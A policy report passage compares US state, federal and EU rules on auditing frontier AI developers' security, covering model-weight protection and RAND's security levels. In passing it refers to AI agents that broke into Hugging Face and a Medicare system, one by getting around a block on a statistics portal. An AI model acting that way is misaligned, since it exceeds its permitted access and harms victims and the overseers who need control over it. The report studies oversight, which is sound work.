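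Even when officials ask for access to the report, the developer may make the permitted redactions. No clause obliges it to give them an unredacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

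### What happens to a developer that breaks the law?

The attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include failing to have the audit done, to publish the report, or to comply with the developer's own framework. An unfavourable report could give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case, though it is not a violation in itself. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

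These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a developer at the revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For OpenAI, it would equal two days' spending on the search for past incidents that it began after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that cared only about the penalty might pay it rather than comply. Most developers would probably care more about a published report that customers, insurers and other regulators could read.

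The attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its own framework, so each specific promise creates another possible violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise less.

A federal law could eventually replace some of these duties. Illinois must designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of its own, if those rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that, unlike California and New York, Illinois will accept only federal rules that include independent third-party audits.

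### Why don't California and New York require audits?

Illinois took most of its text from California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, uses the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $500 million in revenue. It lists the same ten topics for a framework in nearly the same words, including the clause on unreleased weights, and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. A Californian developer that ignores its own security promises therefore breaks the law. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to check, so the state would have to learn of the violation from an incident report, a whistleblower or the company itself.

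An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly third-party audit of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of these audits among several changes intended "to address opposition concerns". The San Francisco Public Press reports that other late changes cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed a duty to report thefts of code in which nobody was physically harmed. Illinois later adopted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California's would have, but kept the narrower definition of a reportable theft.

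An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also required a yearly independent audit, but the final law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the amended RAISE Act and SB 53. Morrison Foerster confirms that neither of those two laws requires an audit.

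An Illinois audit may still matter in the other two states. A developer is likely to write one framework for all three, because the laws cover almost the same topics. If an Illinois auditor reports that the company broke its promises about model weights, California's attorney general can read the redacted report and ask whether the company also violated SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation and assessment. The defence is reasonable for a first law, but it depends on officials being able to check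 the claims, and redacted documents are a poor basis for judging how well a company protects its model weights.

### What did California add in September 2026?

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. Neither obliges any developer to hire one.

The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for independent verification organizations. These are AI auditors that the agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending an organization, for example because of conflicts of interest or failures in its own cybersecurity. Each designated organization then reports annually on its standards, methods and funding.

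SB 813 expressly does not require developers to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still choose an audit because, if someone sues claiming that its model harmed them, an audit under the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The developer could show a jury that it had asked outsiders to look for problems.

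An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced safety standards for systems that went substantially further. The commission might have provided an outside measure of whether a developer's protections are good enough, which Illinois lacks. The enacted law leaves it to the agency to identify standards for auditors, with advice from working groups that must include AI companies' engineers and safety experts.

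The second law regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, an audit of whether a developer's security matches its framework would probably count, even if the developer ordered it voluntarily.

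AB 1405 is more specific than SB 315 about independence. Auditors may not evaluate systems that they designed or operated for the same client, and individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while they audit it. An audit firm also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had a major role at the client in the matter under audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

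AB 1405 also requires the audit report to describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor received. SB 315 does not expressly require this. Such a description would be valuable in a security audit, because a finding of no unauthorised access to the weights means much less if, for example, the company provided logs for only two of its five data centres. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

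Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She sees the two laws as a first step towards later requirements. California has so far prepared to supervise auditors but has required little auditing.

### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. It has no revenue test. Article 55 requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents.

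Unlike the American duties, the European cybersecurity duty applies regardless of what the company has promised. A provider that guarded its weights poorly would break European law even if its own framework didn't cover weight security. But the Act doesn't define "adequate" protection or require a yearly audit to check for it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties, and others must show this another way. Signatories set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. They then adopt protections to meet that goal, and the Code includes a list of these. Developers therefore still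 choose part of their standard, but the Code sets a minimum, which Illinois does not.

The Code lists security reviews by independent outsiders as one way to gain assurance that the protections work, but it does not require a yearly audit by a government-approved body. It separately requires independent external evaluation of the model's risks. A signatory can skip that evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator.

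OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but that doesn't exempt it from Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, which is its most direct way to learn how a company protects its weights. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or to source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. These powers are the closest European law comes to a compulsory outside audit, but the Commission decides when to begin one, and its evaluations focus more on the model than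 on the company's buildings, staff and networks.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is far harder to treat as a routine expense than the penalties in Illinois. Providers whose models were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

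### The laws side by side

| Law | Duty | Standard | Assessor | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers follow a published framework and hire an auditor yearly, from 2028 | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | Independent third party that the developer chooses and pays | Summary and redacted report within 30 days of receipt | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
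| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | The developer's own framework | No outside auditor | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The developer's own framework | No outside auditor | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | The state designates verification organisations; developers need not use them | Criteria that the state must publish by 2028 | Designated organisation, if a developer hires one | Criteria for designation; organisations report yearly to the state | Loss of designation |
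| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state from 2029 | Recognised industry standards and rules on independence | Registered auditor, if someone orders an audit | Auditors' registration details, but not their audit reports | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers ensure adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Article 55; signatories can rely on the Code | The Commission or experts it appoints, when it decides to investigate | No duty to publish a security audit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

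## What would pending bills, procurement rules and the White House accord add?

The most detailed US federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require yearly audits nationwide. It would also make the largest developers pay for a continuing outside judgement of whether their protections are good enough, which Illinois does not require. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026, and one of its two main sponsors is rewriting it. Two other routes need no new law. Congress has told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the year.

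### Two earlier attempts

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also required reasonable digital and physical protections against unauthorised access, appropriate to the risk from sophisticated attackers, so an auditor could have faulted a developer for weak security even if the company had kept all its own promises. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the calculation threshold but dropped the audit and security requirements.

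Also in September 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies training models above the same threshold report to it every quarter. The reports would have described how the companies protected their training runs and model weights, and what their red-teaming had found. The proposal did not include an outside auditor, so officials would have learned only what the companies told them. It rested on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it never took effect.

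### Whom would the FRONTIER Act cover?

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would sort developers into three tiers and add duties at each one. It would count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
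|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register with the government; hire an auditor every year |
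| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its protections are adequate |

The federal bill's spending test would cover some companies that Illinois would not. A start-up that earns $20 million a year and has spent $1.2 billion of its investors' money would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois, because its revenue is far below the state's threshold of $500 million a year. Conversely, a software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need an auditor in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

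Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That is an odd choice, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If a company learned to build a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, Congress would have to change the law before officials could cover that model.

### What does it say about securing weights?

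A large developer would have to explain in its published framework how it carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The word "nonpublic" avoids the ambiguity of "unreleased" in the Illinois and California laws. The weights behind a commercial chatbot are not public, so they would clearly still be covered after the model's launch. The clause is otherwise as narrow as the Illinois one and leaves out source code, for example.

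A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including this part. The sponsors' wider discussion draft would also have given CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, a permanent legal basis, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

These minimum requirements could close the largest gap in the Illinois law, which lets a developer with weak security pass its audit by promising little. But the bill does not say how demanding the requirements should be. The under secretary could require every large developer to withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service, or only require each framework to contain a chapter on weight security.

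The bill also leaves unclear what would happen to a developer whose framework fell short. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But the section of the bill that requires developers to publish a framework does not repeat this, and the bill's penalties apply to violations of that section. A developer could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for an inadequate framework. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill.

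The bill is stronger on incidents. Unlike in Illinois, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model would be a critical safety incident even if no one was hurt. A developer would have to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that such an incident had occurred.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the Medicare breach shows how much could depend on that phrase. OpenAI could have argued that an agent that got around a block on a statistics portal was still under its control. If the breach had counted, the company would have had to report it by about 15 August, 72 hours after the date by which its security team had documented it and nearly four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. However, the report would have gone confidentially to an American official, and the bill doesn't require developers to warn the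 victim.

### How would the yearly audit differ from the one in Illinois?

Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois law. The auditor would again assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, and the developer would again choose and pay the auditor. The developer would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

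The FRONTIER Act mainly improves auditors' access. The Illinois law mentions only "materials", while the Act adds records, personnel and systems. An auditor who read that two employees approve every request for the model weights could insist on interviewing those employees and looking at the approval software. The developer could still impose security rules, as in Illinois.

A company that already qualified as large would have to publish its framework and hire its auditor by the same date, one year after the bill became law, so its first audit might cover little evidence of whether the company follows the framework.

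The bill is unclear about who would see the full report. One clause gives the under secretary and the attorney general access to a redacted copy on request. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the under secretary the unredacted version. If the second clause prevails, at least the under secretary could read the findings on how well model weights are secured, which developers have the best reasons to keep from the public.

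Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without the required auditor could owe $100 million, whereas Illinois caps the penalty for a repeated violation at $3 million. Either the federal attorney general or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive incident reports could sue.

### What would the licensed organisations assess?

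As a second check, very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the under secretary licenses. To obtain a licence, the body would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. It could hire specialists for part of the work, such as a penetration test of a data centre, but would remain responsible for the result.

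The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, not just whether the developer had followed its own rules. The assessment would cover catastrophic risks from models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm that the developer's "storage" of a model contributes to, so the organisation could consider what would happen if someone stole the weights and used them to build a weapon.

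The assessment would follow a timetable:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
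4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the under secretary a response that includes this opinion.

If the organisation learned between reports that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to say so. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. A yearly visit would probably have missed the short-lived warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and these provisions would make such warnings easier to catch.

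The bill requires the under secretary to write rules on when a developer must take corrective action, but does not itself oblige developers to carry out the recommendations. Until those rules existed, a developer could answer that it intended to do nothing, and the organisation could only report that this was inadequate.

Oddly, the bill's standard for "adequate" also requires less security for more useful models. The developer must reduce the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits, and there is a 1% yearly chance that thieves copy it and cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model passes easily. It would pass even without a $50 million security upgrade that would halve the risk and prevent $500 million of expected harm a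 year. The developer would have to make the upgrade if the bill required any protection whose benefits exceeded its cost.

The under secretary's minimum requirements might correct for this. An assessor would still have to estimate the likelihood of events with almost no precedent, such as a foreign government stealing the weights. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

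Fathom, which promotes independent verification and so has an interest in the outcome, sees the flexibility as a strength. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too fast for a law to prescribe tests, and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would do better. That would require verifiers to face consequences when they are wrong. The bill would have the under secretary revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also shield licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe at a developer they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Their main incentive to assess developers carefully would therefore be the threat of losing their licence.

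### Could the government stop a developer's work?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licensed organisation that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before that, unless there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

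The secretary could issue a limited order, such as one forbidding a developer to run a model on any internet-connected server until the developer had repaired its access controls. Such orders would be useful for containment and for correcting weak security discovered before a theft, but they could not recover weights that thieves had already copied.

The threshold is high because the bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as the Illinois law. Nothing in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents came close to it. The secretary might have argued in July that agents able to break into one company could soon do far worse, but OpenAI would have replied that this was speculation, not an imminent danger. Fines and published reports would matter more for ordinary security failures.

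The bill would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Developers that dislike the new power might still welcome the predictability.

### What would happen to the state laws?

As introduced, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets closely related state laws and names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses in general or protect children, and they could set rules for their own use of AI.

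This could leave a gap in required audits, because the clause has no delayed start, while the federal audit duty begins a year after the bill becomes law. If the bill became law in December 2027, Illinois would lose its audit requirement just before it took effect, and developers would not need a federal auditor until December 2028. The software company in the earlier example, which spends too little on AI to need a federal audit, would not need an audit at all.

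Trahan began to change this part in November 2026. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that her new outline, dated 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

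With a floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois would require audits of some companies that the federal bill leaves out. The federal bill would set minimum requirements that Illinois lacks and give the auditor better access. If a court compared the laws as a whole, the Illinois audit might disappear. If it compared them clause by clause, a developer might need to satisfy both.

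At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. In principle, both aims could be met if the federal audit were at least as strict as Illinois's in every respect, because a developer could then follow one set of rules without anyone losing protection.

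The bill's prospects depend on the new Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which should help Trahan's version, but President Trump prefers self-policing and can veto it.

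### Security as a condition of selling to the Pentagon

Congress has already used the government's purchasing power to address AI security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework for the digital and physical security of the AI it acquires. The framework must cover disloyal employees, tampering, poisoned training data, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It should be strictest for the systems that capable attackers would most want.

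The section's definition of covered technology includes source code and development methods as well as model weights. That makes it closer than the state laws to what RAND says a developer needs to protect. It is also closer to a conventional security audit, because it addresses security rather than catastrophic risk in general.

Section 1513 requires the department to build on its existing rules where it can and does not create a new corps of auditors. Those rules include the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show, in some cases to an outside assessor, that they protect sensitive government information. Extending that scheme to AI would take care, because a contractor can pass by protecting the computers that hold the government's documents, while a developer's weights may be on different machines that also serve millions of ordinary customers. An assessor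 who looked only at the Pentagon's copy of a model could miss a badly guarded copy of the same weights in the company's research division.

Congress asked for a progress report by mid-June 2026. The framework would bind a developer only once the department wrote it into contracts, and a company could avoid it by not selling to the military. A developer that does sell to the military might improve security for all its customers, since keeping one well-guarded set of weights is easier than keeping two sets under different rules.

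### What does the White House accord ask an auditor to check?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: each company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, hires an independent outsider to assess them, and appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

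The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to the legal analysis in Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. The companies will work out standards together at regular meetings. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

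Under the White House accord, an outside assessor would check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, a developer that sets low goals could still receive a good assessment, as it could under the Illinois law.

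OpenAI decided to let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. An auditor might conclude that detection had worked as intended, because the alert arrived. The auditor could call the decision to continue a failure only if the company had a rule on when staff must stop a test.

The accord sets a firmer standard for containment, because the companies promise controls that stop their models from hacking into computer systems or entering them in ways nobody intended. This promise covers a result as well as a procedure, so the auditor could compare it with what the models did. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would both count against OpenAI.

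The accord's listed aims do not include protecting model weights from theft. The accord mentions cybersecurity only as one of the areas, alongside biological and chemical threats, in which companies should monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment". This most naturally refers to a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, rather than the risk of a spy copying the model. A company could add its own security to the controls that the auditor examines, but the accord does not require it to.

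The administration has since tried to speed things up. Its AI task force formally adopted a charter in October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
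- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

If the companies keep to the first date, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, the auditors could start a month before the minimum standards exist. They could use that month to study the companies' systems and comment on draft standards, but they could not yet judge whether the companies met them. An auditor that helps write the standards and later checks compliance with them would be reviewing its own work.

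The "minimum internal standards" could differ among the six companies. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, so one company's auditor might attack its test environments while another's might only read its policies. Both companies could then announce that an independent auditor had found their controls to be working. Readers would have little basis for comparing the two, and the accord doesn't promise them a published report.

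A company that missed the deadlines would mainly risk embarrassment. If it falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive, but could not make the company hire one. Australia's planned regulator, by contrast, could penalise a developer for refusing an independent check.

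## What would the auditor examine?

Nearly every proposal would have the auditor check who can copy or alter a developer's model weights. Some also include research methods, training data and suppliers, some include the company's control over its own AI agents, and a few include harms that computer security has never covered. Most people in the field use the five security levels that RAND published in 2024 for protecting the weights.

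### An inventory of assets

An auditor has to know what a company holds before judging how well the company protects it. The table divides a developer's assets into seven groups. Most of the controls appear in RAND's study or in a stricter draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives examples of what an auditor could ask for.

| Asset | Main threats | Controls | Evidence |
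|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies or alters the file | Keep copies on a few dedicated servers; encrypt them; require two people to approve access | A register of every copy, access logs, a sample of approvals |
| Training methods and code | A rival learns how to build an equal model; an intruder changes the code | Limit who can read each project; have a second engineer review every change | Lists of permissions, the history of changes, records of large downloads |
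| Training data | An attacker plants examples that teach the model hidden behaviour | Record where data came from; isolate new data until someone has screened it | Origin records for a sample of datasets, lists of rejected files |
| User data | An intruder or employee reads customers' conversations | Restrict staff access; delete old data on schedule | Logs of who opened conversations, proof of deletion |
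| Computing hardware and sites | An intruder enters the building, taps a cable or plugs in a device | Guard the entrances; sweep for unauthorised devices; use tamper-resistant chips | Visitor logs, an equipment inventory that the auditor checks on site |
| Staff and contractors | An employee steals, takes a bribe or loses a password to a thief | Check backgrounds; monitor sensitive access; remove access when people leave | A list of everyone with access, records for a sample of leavers |
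| Suppliers and cloud hosts | A compromised component or a host's employee gives an attacker a way in | Vet suppliers; list all outside software; demand protection equal to the developer's own | Contracts, outside assessments of the host, the software list |

The register of weights may be the hardest item to verify, because a developer can list only the copies it knows about. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes taking a forgotten, less secure copy. RAND also distinguishes five settings in which a developer needs to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public API, and a customer's own premises. If the register lists forty copies and the company's storage records show fifty files of the same size, the auditor should ask about the other ten.

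Auditors have weaker evidence about whether research methods have stayed secret. An auditor can check whether too many employees have access to a secret project, but can't rule out that one of them described it to a friend at a rival company. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies.

The auditor would also need to examine any personal computers that staff can use to reach the developer's systems. RAND describes how the break-in at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began on an employee's personal computer, which ran a media program with a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A developer with excellent security at its data centre could still have its weights stolen if engineers can reach them from a computer like that.

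At a rented data centre, the developer decides who can log in, but the host hires the guards and repairs the servers. An auditor whose only contract is with the developer may have no right to enter the building. That would be a serious gap, because these sites hold the weights, the algorithms and the training data together. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls this concentration of value unprecedented. A law could require developers to include a right of entry for auditors in their contracts with hosts.

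Computing hardware can also reveal activity the company has not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company divides its computing power among projects. If a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for only 80,000, the rest might be idle or training a model the auditor has never heard of.

### How does RAND's scale work?

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. They compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee, reading the faint signals that equipment gives off, and seizing the building with an army. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. The researchers sorted the methods into nine groups:

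- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing login details
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on them
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people

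The experts then estimated, on a scale from one to five, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each class can do everything the class below it can. A security level is the protection a developer needs against one of these classes and includes all the controls of the levels below.

| Level | Whom it should withstand | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
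| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, constant penetration testing, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use, four layers |
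| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

RAND is less confident about the highest level, SL5. It says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most of its attackers.

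Even "likely" is a weaker claim than it seems, because RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation. Suppose a developer's defences stop 90% of attacks of a certain type. If attackers make ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. RAND's SL4 attackers include countries that can mount more than 100 such operations a year, although not all against one company. An auditor who reports that a developer meets SL4 should therefore explain that the rating doesn't mean the developer's weights will probably stay secure for the next decade.

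A developer can't make up for weak security in one area by spending more in another, because each group of attack methods can be a separate route to the weights. An auditor who gave a company nine out of ten for software security and two out of ten for physical security shouldn't report an average of five and a half, because a thief would target the physical security.

Some of the levels also refer to existing standards that an auditor can check against. SL3 includes NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and SL4 includes the strictest ordinary requirements for cloud services sold to US agencies.

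RAND says that its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but argued about details of SL3. On the highest levels, some thought that the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even if an auditor checked every SL4 control on RAND's list, a competent colleague could still deny that the company was safe from foreign intelligence services.

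Experts disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying them takes about 230 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some thought such limits would work well without getting in the way of normal use, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few dozen or fewer.

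The scale is also limited as the basis for a law because it measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out poisoned training data, customers' misuse of a model, and tampering, so a law that simply required "SL3" would not cover them.

### New standards for the highest levels

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, data centre operators, chip makers and security specialists to plan for SL5. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. It expects an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

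The draft places a developer's research on a network with no outside connections. Inside it are "weight enclaves", smaller areas for machines that handle the weights directly. Each enclave has to fit inside a single building and can run only software that the company has tested and approved. Staff who need to move more data than the narrow connection allows have to carry it out on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

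The draft covers more than RAND's levels do, including research and software that would help a rival, material that could poison a model, and outputs that could help someone copy a model. It is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that many American organisations use. An overlay lists only what to add or change for a particular purpose, so an auditor who knows the catalogue only has to learn the differences. This first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it isn't yet a complete checklist. It also leaves open whether private companies can investigate their own staff thoroughly enough without government help.

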